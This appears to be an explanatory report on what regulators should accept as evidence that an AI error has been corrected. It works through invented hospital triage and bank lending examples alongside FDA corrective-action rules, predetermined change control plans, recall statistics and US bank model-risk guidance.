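# What regulators should accept as evidence that an AI error can be fixed

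## What is the difference between explaining an AI error and correcting it?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system makes a harmful mistake, its maker may offer an explanation of what went wrong, a correction, or both. Regulators of medical devices, banks and AI products all have rules that bear on explanation and correction. An engineer can know a good deal about why an AI system that learns from data fails and still not know how to change it so that it stops failing. People easily confuse explanation with correction because, with most other machines, a good explanation of a fault is nearly a repair plan. For example, a mechanic who finds a cracked hose replaces it.

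Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. A nurse rings the urgent patients straight away, and the routine ones wait until the next day. After some months, a doctor notices that the model had marked several real emergencies as routine. The model's maker investigates and finds a signal inside the model that rises when a message describes an emergency. In the missed cases the signal rose as it should, but it had almost no effect on the output. The maker says it now understands the fault and can fix it.

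That statement bundles together five claims, and the maker could be right about some of them and wrong about others.

1. The maker has detected the error. Doctors have compared the model's output with their own conclusions, and the missed emergencies are real.
2. The maker has found the cause. The weak effect of the signal produced the misses, and doesn't merely go along with them.
3. A change alters the output. When engineers strengthen the signal, some messages move from routine to urgent.
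4. The change removes the error on new cases. Emergencies that nobody looked at while designing the change now come out as urgent too.
5. The removal lasts. A year on, with different patients and perhaps a newer version of the model, they still do.

So far the maker has good evidence of the error, some evidence about its cause, and no evidence that a repair exists. The hospital is invented, but *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on real models, in which the best method corrected only a minority of the missed hazards.

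### What an explanation contains

An explanation is an account of how or why an AI system produced an output. Whether it is a good one depends on who receives it. A patient whose message sat unread overnight may want to know that a computer sorted it, roughly on what basis, and how to get a person to look again. The nurse who operates the system needs to know which kinds of message it handles badly, so that she can overrule it. An engineer needs information that helps her fix the system, and an explanation that is fair to the patient could be useless for that.

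The terminology is inconsistent. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), uses "explainability" for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and "interpretability" for what its output means to the people using it. Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of models call their field "mechanistic interpretability", which is close to the opposite usage.

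When their work goes well, those researchers produce a mechanistic explanation, an account of a model in terms of its internal components and activity, which they test by changing them. They often start with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to find out what information it holds. A probe might show that the triage model's activity differs between emergencies and routine messages. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a probe alone shows only what information someone can read out of the model. By the survey's criteria, a mechanistic analysis must address the model's internals and also intervene on them to establish cause and effect.

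Other definitions are stricter. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that an explanation should predict what happens on new examples, and that it is always relative to a particular behaviour and distribution of examples. An explanation that engineers worked out on one hospital's messages may therefore not apply to another's. Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) restates, an explanation must concern the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a continuous chain from cause to effect, and make predictions that could turn out false.

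An engineer could meet all of these demanding standards without repairing anything. Accurate predictions on new examples can include which emergencies the model will miss. A test by intervention succeeds when the output changes as the engineer predicted, even if it changes from right to wrong. Removing the signal and finding that the model misses even more emergencies, as predicted, would be a valid test of the explanation.

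Correcting an error doesn't prove that its explanation is right, either. Barez and colleagues point out that showing an intervention can change a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. Strengthening the signal might raise the urgency rating of all messages, from emergencies to repeat prescriptions. They also warn that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, because engineers who find one pathway to a behaviour may not be able to tell whether others contribute. They describe the wider belief that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested.

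### Correcting a fault and removing its cause

A correction is a change that removes a detected error from a system's behaviour. Quality managers distinguish it from a corrective action, and medical device regulators have adopted their terms. *Corrective and Preventive Action Basics* (Tartal, 2014), a set of training slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), quotes the definitions in the 2005 edition of the international standard ISO 9000. A correction eliminates a detected nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement, while a corrective action eliminates its cause to prevent it from recurring. In a factory, re-drilling a bad part is a correction and replacing the worn drill bit is a corrective action. The 2015 edition kept the distinction, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, and ISO has since published a newer edition (ISO, 2026).

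Suppose the triage maker adds a rule that sends every message containing "chest pain" to the urgent pile. The rule corrects the misses that involved those words, but whatever made the model sort them as routine is still there, so it may miss the next patient who writes "tight across my ribs". If the maker instead found that its training examples were mislabelled, corrected the labels and retrained the model, it would be trying to fix the cause. Tartal's slides also include ISO's note that a nonconformity can have more than one cause, so a single internal signal that a maker presents as the full explanation may be only part of it.

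The slides list investigating the cause and confirming that the action works as separate steps. Quality managers use the term "effectiveness check" for a test of whether the fault has stopped after a corrective action. The term "corrective action" can confuse readers because the European Union's AI Act also uses it for withdrawing, disabling or recalling a system, none of which repairs anything.

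An error is remediable if someone can correct it at acceptable cost and without causing unacceptable new errors. Explaining an error doesn't show that it is remediable. Suppose half the patients a model missed never mentioned their worst symptom. The cause of those misses is clear, but no change to the model will help, because the information never reached it. Engineers can also correct an error without explaining it, as when they retrain a model on more examples and the error goes away, but nobody learns what had been wrong.

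### Why learned models differ from ordinary software

A programmer writes the instructions for ordinary software and can often trace a fault to a specific line, such as one with the wrong threshold, and change it. In a learned model, a training procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. Each output depends on a great many weights, so the triage model has no single line that a programmer could change to stop it from treating chest pain as routine.

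Changing ordinary software can still introduce new defects. FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation*, guidance from 2002, reports an analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. FDA staff attributed 242 of them to software failures, and in 192 of those (79%), the defect was introduced by a change made after the product's first release. The agency also warned that the ease of changing software leads people to believe that its problems are easy to correct. Because a small local change can have a large effect on the whole system, FDA told developers to follow every change with regression testing, which checks that the parts they didn't touch still work. A newer FDA guidance document replaces only one section of the 2002 guidance and leaves this advice in place.

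With a learned model, it is much harder to tell which parts a change didn't affect, because many of the weights that process a message about chest pain also process one about a repeat prescription. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework that changes during training may fundamentally alter a system's performance. It also listed ways AI differs from traditional software, including that it is difficult to determine what to test and that side effects can't be predicted or detected "beyond statistical measures". The maker therefore can't use the design to show that prescription messages are safe from the change, and somebody has to run those messages through the model and count the errors.

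### Where a maker can make a change

There are six places to intervene.

- In the data and labels, engineers can correct or remove bad records and wrongly labelled examples, and then train the model again.
- In the weights, they can train the existing model further on chosen examples, which they call fine-tuning, or edit particular weights directly.
- In the internal activity at run time, they can leave the weights alone and alter the model's activity while it runs in order to change its output, which researchers call steering.
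- In the prompt, if the system is a language model, they can rewrite its standing instructions, for instance by adding a reminder to look for emergencies.
- In an output filter, a separate rule or program can check each answer before it reaches the nurse and override the suspect ones.
- In the conditions of use, the hospital can restrict the model to certain messages or have a nurse read everything in the routine pile.

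Knowing the cause doesn't tell the maker which of these will work. After its discovery, the maker would naturally try steering the model by strengthening the neglected signal, but the chest-pain rule (an output filter) might catch more emergencies without anyone understanding the model. Changing the conditions of use usually leaves the error in place but limits its harm, which makes it a compensating control. An explanation may be more useful for this kind of control than for correction. For example, Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor to flag likely errors for a person to review.

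### Counting what a change does

Suppose the hospital collects 1,000 new messages, and its doctors agree that 100 are emergencies and 900 are routine. It keeps them as held-out test cases, which nobody who designs or tunes the correction gets to see. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), from the regulators' group IMDRF, says that test data should be independent of training data and lists shared patients and shared sites as possible sources of dependence. For example, if the engineers studied a patient's first message, a second message from that patient isn't really a new case.

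The hospital runs the old and the changed model on all 1,000 messages and compares their outputs case by case. The hospital and the numbers are invented.

| Doctors' verdict | Right before and after | Wrong before, right after | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before and after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 64 | 18 | 6 | 12 | 100 |
| Routine | 765 | 9 | 45 | 81 | 900 |

A false negative is a real hazard or condition that the system fails to flag. The old model had 30 of them (18 plus 12), and the changed model has 18 (6 plus 12). Sensitivity, which machine-learning engineers call recall, is the share of real hazards that the system flags, and it rises from 70% to 82%. Specificity, the share of harmless cases that the system does not flag, falls from 90% to 86%.

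A maker could truthfully announce the rise in sensitivity without mentioning the six emergencies that the old model caught and the new one misses. These are regressions, cases that the system handled correctly before a change and gets wrong after it. The 45 routine messages that the new model wrongly flags are also regressions. Altogether the change fixes 27 cases and breaks 51. The hospital may still want it, since on balance it catches 12 more emergencies in exchange for 36 more needless phone calls. But 18 emergencies in every 100 still go to the routine pile, so the change has reduced the error without removing it.

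Somebody should set an acceptance criterion, or pass mark, before the test is run to determine whether that result is good enough. Otherwise the maker can pick whichever percentage makes the change look best. IMDRF's 2026 draft recommends something close to this for devices already in use, with thresholds that makers specify beforehand and separate figures for clinically relevant subgroups, because the average can rise even when one group of patients sees no improvement. With only 100 emergencies, chance alone could also move these counts by several cases.

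Even a clear pass applies only to one version of the model and one set of messages. Patients and the way they write change. The draft also lists the risk that a device gets worse because an outside supplier changed a general-purpose model inside it. Barez and colleagues note that when a model keeps changing after release, an earlier evaluation describes a version that is no longer running.

A regulator deciding whether the hospital may go on using the model has to choose which of the five claims to require and what proof to accept. If it requires only an explanation of the cause, the maker can comply while the hospital goes on missing emergencies. Results on held-out cases are much closer to what patients need, but they cover only the kinds of case in the test. Barez and colleagues argue that two models with identical outputs may work in quite different ways, one of them through a shortcut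 that fails in unfamiliar conditions, so a regulator could still learn something from evidence about the cause that it couldn't learn from test results. Proof that the error stays removed takes time to collect, and meanwhile the hospital must either do without the model or rely on compensating controls.

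## What must a medical device maker show before a fault counts as corrected?

If the triage model were a medical device sold in the United States, FDA rules would require its maker to show that the remedy works and does no damage elsewhere. Finding the cause, such as a neglected signal inside the model, would be only one step in the process.

### From a complaint to a corrective action

Until February 2026, one paragraph of the federal regulations, 21 CFR 820.100(a), set out the process, which device makers call CAPA, short for corrective and preventive action. *Corrective and Preventive Action Subsystem*, a set of conference slides by the FDA device specialist Laiza Garcia, goes through the steps in order. The right-hand column applies each step to the invented hospital.

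| Paragraph | What the maker had to do | In the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(1) | Analyse complaints, service records and other data for causes of quality problems | Collect the doctors' reports and search for similar misses |
| (a)(2) | Investigate the cause | Find out why the model marked emergencies as routine |
| (a)(3) | Identify the action needed to correct the problem and prevent its recurrence | Choose, say, between relabelling the training data and adding a filter |
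| (a)(4) | Verify or validate the action | Run the changed model on new messages and count the errors |
| (a)(5) | Implement and record the change | Install the new version and document it |
| (a)(6) and (7) | Inform the people responsible for quality, and management | Brief the engineers and the executives |

Under the standard of proof in paragraph (a)(4), the maker had to make sure that the action "is effective and does not adversely affect the finished device". A change can do well on the first test and badly on the second. In the hospital's trial, the changed model caught a net 12 more emergencies but got 51 messages wrong that the old model had handled correctly. The paragraph set no numerical limit on new errors. When FDA issued the rule in 1996, it wrote that the degree of action must suit the size of the problem and the risks. In practice, the maker picks a limit and defends it to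 an inspector.

The choice between verifying and validating also matters. Engineers verify a product by checking it against its specification and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. A triage model could pass verification but fail validation if its specification omitted vaguely described emergencies.

Garcia lists what FDA inspectors look for when they judge whether an action worked. They ask whether the maker can quantify the effect, whether it has set a sensible period for measuring it, and whether the data it watches could reveal a recurrence. They also check later records for the same problem. Recurrences are hard to detect in AI that screens or sorts because false negatives often go unnoticed. A patient whose emergency message was marked as routine may never learn that a model did it. Complaints to the maker could therefore fall to zero while the misses continue.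 To detect a recurrence, somebody would have to reread a sample of the messages that the model marked as routine.

Inspectors also ask whether the maker's investigation considered all the contributing factors, including components, staff, the working environment and the design. A maker that investigated only the internal signal would have trouble here if the nurses had also been using the model on a kind of message it was never meant to sort. In its 1996 comments, FDA wrote that it had seen manufacturers misuse statistics "far too often" to minimize problems instead of addressing them. Garcia's slides are informal advice and don't bind the agency, but the 1996 passages come from FDA's published reasons for the rule.

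A maker can break the law through a poor corrective and preventive action (CAPA) process alone. The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025), a consultancy's newsletter, reports that FDA sent a warning letter in August 2025 to a foreign maker of spirometers, which measure breathing. The agency faulted the maker's weak CAPA process, missing validation of the software's design, and inadequate handling of complaints. The maker had also been selling a device without the required clearance, so the CAPA failings were only part of the case.

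### What changed in February 2026

FDA removed Section 820.100 on 2 February 2026, when a new version of Part 820 took effect. The change was meant to align FDA's rules with those of regulators in other countries, according to its web page *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026). The new version incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485:2016, by reference. Under clause 8.5.2 of that standard, which now covers corrective action, the maker must determine the cause of a nonconformity, act without undue delay to stop it recurring, verify that the action doesn't harm the device's safety or performance, and review whether the action was effective.

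That list is nearly the same as the old one, and FDA described the two sets of requirements, taken as a whole, as substantially similar. One practical difference is that the federal regulations no longer contain the corrective action steps, so readers have to consult a standard that ISO sells.

FDA's own text in the *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) adds some duties that bear on AI. It adopts the definitions in the 2015 edition of ISO 9000, so the difference between correcting a fault and removing its cause is now part of US device law. Makers of devices that run on software must follow the design and development clause of ISO 13485 even if the device is in the lowest risk class, so they can't treat a change to a model as routine maintenance and skip the design controls.

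Makers must also investigate complaints that a device may have failed to meet its specifications, and record any correction or corrective action they took. They may skip the investigation if they have already investigated a similar complaint and can justify relying on it. It's fairly clear which complaints about a cracked hose are similar. This is harder to judge with an AI model, because two missed emergencies can have the same cause or different ones, whether or not they look alike to a complaints clerk. A maker that groups complaints by their wording could therefore miss a second fault.

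On the same day, FDA dropped the inspection technique it had used under the old rule and began following a new compliance program. The questions in Garcia's slides belong to the earlier period, but device makers still have the duty those questions test, which is to show that an action was effective.

### What a recall shows, and what an open one doesn't

The maker keeps the CAPA file, but the faulty devices are in hospitals, and fixing them or taking them away is a recall. US law divides recalls into removals, in which the maker takes the device away from where people use it, and corrections, in which it deals with the device on site, for instance by installing a software patch.

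"Correction" has a wider meaning in recall law than in quality management, and includes relabelling or inspecting a device. If the triage maker sent every hospital a notice telling nurses to reread the routine pile, that could count as a correction in a recall, even though the model would keep making the same mistakes.

"Effectiveness check" also has a different meaning in a recall, where it is a check that customers received the notice and acted on it. FDA terminates the recall once it judges that the firm has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct the product. Neither step tests whether the patched device still makes the error. Any evidence the maker has gathered on that is in the CAPA file.

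*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, August 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's public recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recall events. The makers attributed 109 of the events, covering 935,063 units, to diagnostic or measurement errors and another 44 to a delay or loss of function. Of the 182 events, 79 began within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for all devices that reached the market by the same route.

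The 510(k) route requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not to test it prospectively on people. Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the clearance period and the medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, and Lee and colleagues suggest that pressure from investors to launch quickly may be part of the reason.

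A separate analysis of 903 AI devices authorized up to August 2024 counted 43 recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorization. Devices with missing information about clinical studies also had a higher recall hazard here, 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the evidence was much weaker than in the other analysis. The 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Thin testing before sale may well lead to more recalls, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

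Lee and colleagues found that 108 of the 182 recall events were unresolved when their study ended, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. These data don't show that makers are unable to repair AI errors.

An unresolved recall is one that FDA hasn't terminated. There may be no repair, or the maker may have produced a good patch in the first month that some hospitals still haven't installed, or the patch may be installed everywhere but the paperwork unfinished. Some recalls may be unresolved only because they began a few weeks before the count, which is why the 20 old cases are more worrying than the other 88. A closed recall is just as ambiguous, since a maker can close one by taking every unit off the market without repairing any.

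The 182 events also aren't 182 separate AI errors. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault shared by several products appears several times. Twenty-seven of the events involved physical or biochemical hazards, which a model is unlikely to have caused. Even a "measurement error" in an AI device could come from a sensor. The study also excluded software updates not labelled as recalls, so it may have missed many successful fixes to AI errors. To learn how often corrections work, researchers would need makers' test results from before and after each change, which the recall database doesn't contain.

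In the European Union, the nearest equivalent to a recall is a "field safety corrective action". Under the Medical Device Regulation, this is action by a maker to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident with a device already on the market. Because reducing the risk is enough, a maker can take such an action without correcting the fault. The EU AI Act adds duties for devices that contain AI.

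### Changes that FDA authorizes in advance

A US device maker generally has to apply to FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for a maker that plans to retrain its model several times a year. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which the maker submits with its original application. If FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make the changes listed in it without a new application, provided it follows the plan exactly.

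FDA's current advice for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 edition in August 2025. The FDA Group reports that the revision removed references to Biden-era AI policy. The structure of a plan stayed the same, according to the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The advice isn't binding, but if a maker departs from an authorized plan, its device can be legally adulterated and misbranded, and FDA may then seek a seizure or an injunction.

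The plan opens with a description of modifications. FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Typical changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy and accepting images from another make of camera. The maker states whether people or software will install each change, how often, and whether every hospital will get the same version. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

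Next comes the modification protocol, which is the core of the plan and has four components.

- For data management, the maker sets out how it will collect new data, who decides the right answer for each case, and how it will keep the test cases apart from the rest.
- For re-training, it identifies which parts of the model may change, why, and what will trigger the change, such as a shift in the kind of patients the device sees.
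- For performance evaluation, it fixes the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria.
- For update procedures, it explains how it will install the change, tell users about it, watch how the device performs afterwards and, where applicable, go back to the previous version.

The last part is an impact assessment. For each change, the maker compares the modified device with the unmodified one and weighs the benefits and risks, including bias against particular groups of patients. The maker must also assess the changes in combination, because updates that are harmless separately could cause harm together. For example, one update might make the triage model more cautious about chest pain while another makes it less cautious about older patients.

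FDA generally wants held-out test cases, which it calls sequestered, to come from several sites that didn't supply the training data. It also asks what happens when a maker reuses test cases. Engineers learn a little about the test set from each round of results, and after enough rounds they may be tuning the model to it without having looked at the cases.

FDA also asks whether mistakes by the doctors who decide the right answers are independent of the device's mistakes or tend to coincide with them. If the hospital's doctors saw the model's output before deciding on an answer, they might agree with some of its errors, and the test would then score those errors as correct.

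### When a change misses its pass mark

The FDA gives a hypothetical example of a patient monitor that sounds an alarm when someone becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms and must commit to two acceptance criteria. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

The triage maker could write a similar plan, for example one that allows retraining on new messages and sets two pass marks. The figures from the hospital's trial would then be the result under that plan.

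| Measure | Original model | Pass mark | Changed model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | at least 80% | 82% | pass |
| Specificity | 90% | at least 88% | 86% | fail |

FDA wants the protocol to state that if a change misses any of its criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker will record the failure and not implement the change. The old model then stays in use, even though it misses 12 more emergencies in every 100 than the new one would have. The maker set the 88% threshold in advance and can't simply lower it now, even if a hospital might reasonably prefer the new model. It can still submit a new application for the changed model and argue there that catching more emergencies justifies the extra phone calls.

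The sensitivity result is also weaker than it looks. In FDA's example, the estimate must fall "statistically within" the margin, so the maker has to allow for chance. With only 100 emergencies in the test, an observed sensitivity of 82% is compatible with a true figure from about 73% to 88%. Under a strict reading of the 80% pass mark, the model would therefore fail on sensitivity too.

FDA also asks makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. This prevents small losses from adding up. If the triage maker only had to keep specificity within two points of the last version, five updates could each pass the test and still lower it from 90% to 80%.

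The maker may repeat a failed test only if it investigates the failure and finds that the root cause has nothing to do with the plan itself, in which case FDA doesn't consider the failure unresolvable. For example, the hospital's computer might have cut off the end of each message when it exported the test set. The change must still pass the repeated test. A regulator should also want to see the investigation, because repeated attempts favour the maker. A worthless change that has a 5% chance of passing by luck has about a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

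FDA usually won't see the results before the update goes out. The agency reviews the plan in advance, and the maker then produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it on file. If the maker later applies for some other change, it has to summarize its earlier updates, but FDA doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. The outside check on an individual correction therefore depends largely on inspections. A ProPublica analysis cited by The FDA Group found that by late August 2025 the agency's device center had lost more than 20% of its staff since the start of the Trump administration, and its inspections office had lost 16%.

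FDA recommends that the labelling describe the changes the maker has implemented, the data behind them and the device's current performance. A hospital could learn from this that sensitivity had risen, but it would probably have to run its own comparison to find out which emergencies the new version misses that the old one caught.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

A maker writes its predetermined change control plan (PCCP) before most patients have used the device, so it can't list the errors it doesn't yet know about, which may matter most. The plan can still help with them because FDA authorizes a list of changes, and a change on that list may correct an error the maker didn't foresee. For example, the triage maker needn't have predicted that its model would miss "tight across my ribs". If the plan covers retraining on new messages, and retraining corrects the fault, the maker can go ahead.

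If the plan doesn't cover a remedy, the maker has to assess it under the ordinary rules for modified devices. This could happen if retraining doesn't help and the engineers want to strengthen the neglected signal while the model runs, or to add the chest-pain rule as a filter. A change that could significantly affect safety needs a new application, and a change meant to stop a model from missing emergencies would very likely need one. FDA expects that amending the plan to add the remedy will generally require an application too.

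Even an unexpected improvement can fall outside a plan. In another version of FDA's patient monitor example, the maker retrains the model and discovers that it can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the maker must submit a new application because the plan contained no methods for testing such predictions.

A less visible problem is that the maker also designed the test before anybody knew about the error. If none of the 1,000 held-out messages describes chest pain in everyday words, the maker can follow its plan exactly and end up with a retrained model that meets every criterion but still misses patients who describe it that way. The maker could reduce this risk by requiring in the protocol that later test sets include enough examples of every newly reported type of error. FDA asks which unusual or difficult cases the maker will test, which leaves room for such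 a requirement, but it is up to the maker to propose it.

A plan can help the maker notice an unforeseen problem and limit the harm. In an appendix, FDA asks how the maker will respond to previously unknown risks, detect falling performance in particular patient groups, and track wrong diagnoses that aren't serious enough to count as adverse events. It also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

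Returning to an earlier version works well when an update caused the error. It doesn't help with an error that was there from the start, as in the triage case, where the original model missed the emergencies. The hospital would then need a compensating control, such as a nurse reading the cases marked routine, for as long as the new application takes.

### What makers have to explain

Corrective action and the PCCP both involve some explanation. In corrective action, the maker investigates causes, and in the PCCP it gives a reason for each change it plans to make to the model. FDA addresses explanation more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which covers what to submit for an AI device and how to manage the device over its life.

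In that draft, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), FDA emphasized transparency and explainability as important in showing that a device is safe and effective. The agency wants people beyond the immediate users to understand the device's architecture and logic, and how to interpret and use its outputs. A hospital that understands what the triage model takes into account may suspect it sooner when emergencies are missed, and may be better able to decide which messages to keep away from it. But a description supplied with a new device can't include the cause of a fault that nobody has found yet, and it doesn't show whether a repair would work.

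The draft guidance is not yet final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 FDA listed finalizing it among its top priorities for the new fiscal year, along with drafting guidance on generative AI, which produces text or images. In August, the agency had asked for public comments on generative AI devices in a discussion paper covering risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026).

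Monitoring a corrected fault may be the hardest of these. If a triage model gives one of two answers, the maker can tell whether it has repeated an old mistake. But a generative model that summarizes each message can leave out chest pain in one summary and understate it in the next, and the maker would have to decide whether the understatement is the fault it already corrected or a new one.

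## What do financial regulators ask of a model that has gone wrong?

Supervisory guidance and consumer law both apply when a US bank's lending model makes mistakes. Bank supervisors publish guidance on managing models, including how to repair them, mainly to protect banks from losses, but banks don't have to follow it. Consumer law is binding and gives people who are refused credit a right to the reasons, and a right to make credit bureaus investigate mistakes in their files. It generally doesn't require anyone to repair the model.

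Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide applications for personal loans. The model gives much lower scores to people who have moved house recently, because most of the recent movers in its training data were students, and many of them didn't repay. When nurses on short contracts start applying, the model rejects most of them because they move every year, even though they repay as reliably as anyone else.

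### How the guidance deals with a faulty model

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that US banks had used since 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13.

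SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from models. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. If the model wrongly refuses a nurse a loan, she may be unable to replace her car, but only the bank's small loss of interest clearly counts under the new definition. SR 26-2 also tells banks to match their effort to a model's purpose and how much business depends on it, so a bank could give a small loan program very little scrutiny.

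Validation of a bank's model has three parts. To assess the first, conceptual soundness, the bank examines the model's design, its assumptions, the choice of data and the tests its developers ran. The agencies write that evaluating a model's theoretical construction may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. A bank could measure how strongly time at the current address affects the score, or compare the model's decisions with those of a second model. Either check might lead someone to ask why recent movers score so poorly, but neither would show how to fix the problem.

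The second part, outcomes analysis, compares the model's outputs with what happened. If the bank finds material errors, or results that stay outside its own performance thresholds, "model adjustment, recalibration, or redevelopment may be warranted". Recalibration usually means rescaling a model's predictions to match observed results, and redevelopment means rebuilding the model. If the model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default and 9% do, recalibration may be enough. It probably wouldn't help the nurses, because the model ranks them wrongly against other applicants.

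Outcomes analysis also cannot detect wrongful refusals in lending, because the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The model's predictions for approved borrowers could be perfect while it turns away hundreds of good customers. The 2011 guidance warned that a model's users may wrongly believe the risk is low because its decisions appear favourable to the bank. To find wrongful refusals, a bank has to run a separate test, such as lending to a small random sample of the people the model rejects and seeing how many repay.

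The third part is ongoing monitoring, in which the bank checks whether the model still works as its customers, products and markets change. The arrival of the nurses is one such change. A model that no longer performs as expected may warrant "overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment", depending on the bank's policy. With an overlay, the bank adjusts the model's output without changing the model, for example by adding points to the nurses' scores. The 2011 guidance also accepted cautious adjustments to outputs, but said they were not an "excuse to avoid improving models".

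Someone also has to get the model repaired. The agencies rely on what they call effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by experts who have the skill to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. Standing matters because a validator may understand the residence problem and still lose the argument with the head of lending. If the bank bought the model, the vendor may also keep the code and data to itself, in which case the bank could detect the error but would need the vendor to correct it.

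SR 26-2 gives much less guidance on how a bank should prove that a repair worked. Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model sooner with suitable controls, such as closer monitoring. A bank rushing to replace a faulty model might well do that. The agencies set no pass mark for the new version and don't ask for a count of regressions.

The old guidance was more specific. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, lists several topics that the agencies no longer discuss in detail. One is parallel outcomes analysis, in which a bank tests both the original and the adjusted model against actual outcomes. This is similar to the before-and-after comparison in the hospital example. Another is override analysis, in which the bank studies the cases where staff overruled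 the model. If loan officers often approved nurses whom the model had rejected, and the nurses repaid their loans, the bank would have good evidence that the model needed repair. Banks can still do both analyses, and large ones probably will, but examiners can no longer cite the passage that describes them.

### How much force the guidance has

The agencies write that SR 26-2 doesn't set enforceable standards and that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. According to Orrick, the earlier threshold was $1 billion. The guidance may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models.

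The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also rescinded the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. Examiners therefore lost both the general text and an older one on the kind of model that refused the nurses.

According to a footnote in SR 26-2, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that lost a large sum through a model it had never tested could face action on that basis. Wrongly refusing creditworthy nurses is unlikely to endanger a bank, so the footnote doesn't help them much.

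It has also become harder for examiners to criticize banks. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* lists a final rule of 27 August on unsafe or unsound practices and on "matters requiring attention", the written criticisms that examiners expect a bank to resolve. An OCC announcement, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, describes the related changes as focusing attention on issues that materially affect safety, soundness and legal compliance. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

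Banks might treat the guidance as mandatory in practice. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, notes that SR 11-7 was also guidance, yet the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was legally a rule. The piece predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge their models. That seems likely, but a bank with a weak answer can now quote a sentence from its own supervisors in its defense.

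### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and other AI models, except generative AI and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, such as moving money. A footnote says both are excluded because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and tells banks to rely on their general risk management to choose suitable controls. The guidance would apply to the nurses' bank if it used an ordinary credit model, but not if a language model read the applications and recommended decisions.

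The American Banker article agrees that the old framework didn't suit language models but objects to removing it without a replacement. It argues that when several agents work in a chain, each one's output becomes the next one's input, so a flawed decision can spread. It would then be difficult to tell which component had made the error, let alone which one to repair.

The agencies promised in April to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but the OCC's list of bulletins, which runs to 2 December 2026, doesn't include one. Meanwhile, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun raising AI in routine examinations. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026,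 *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general took their concerns to Congress the same month. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

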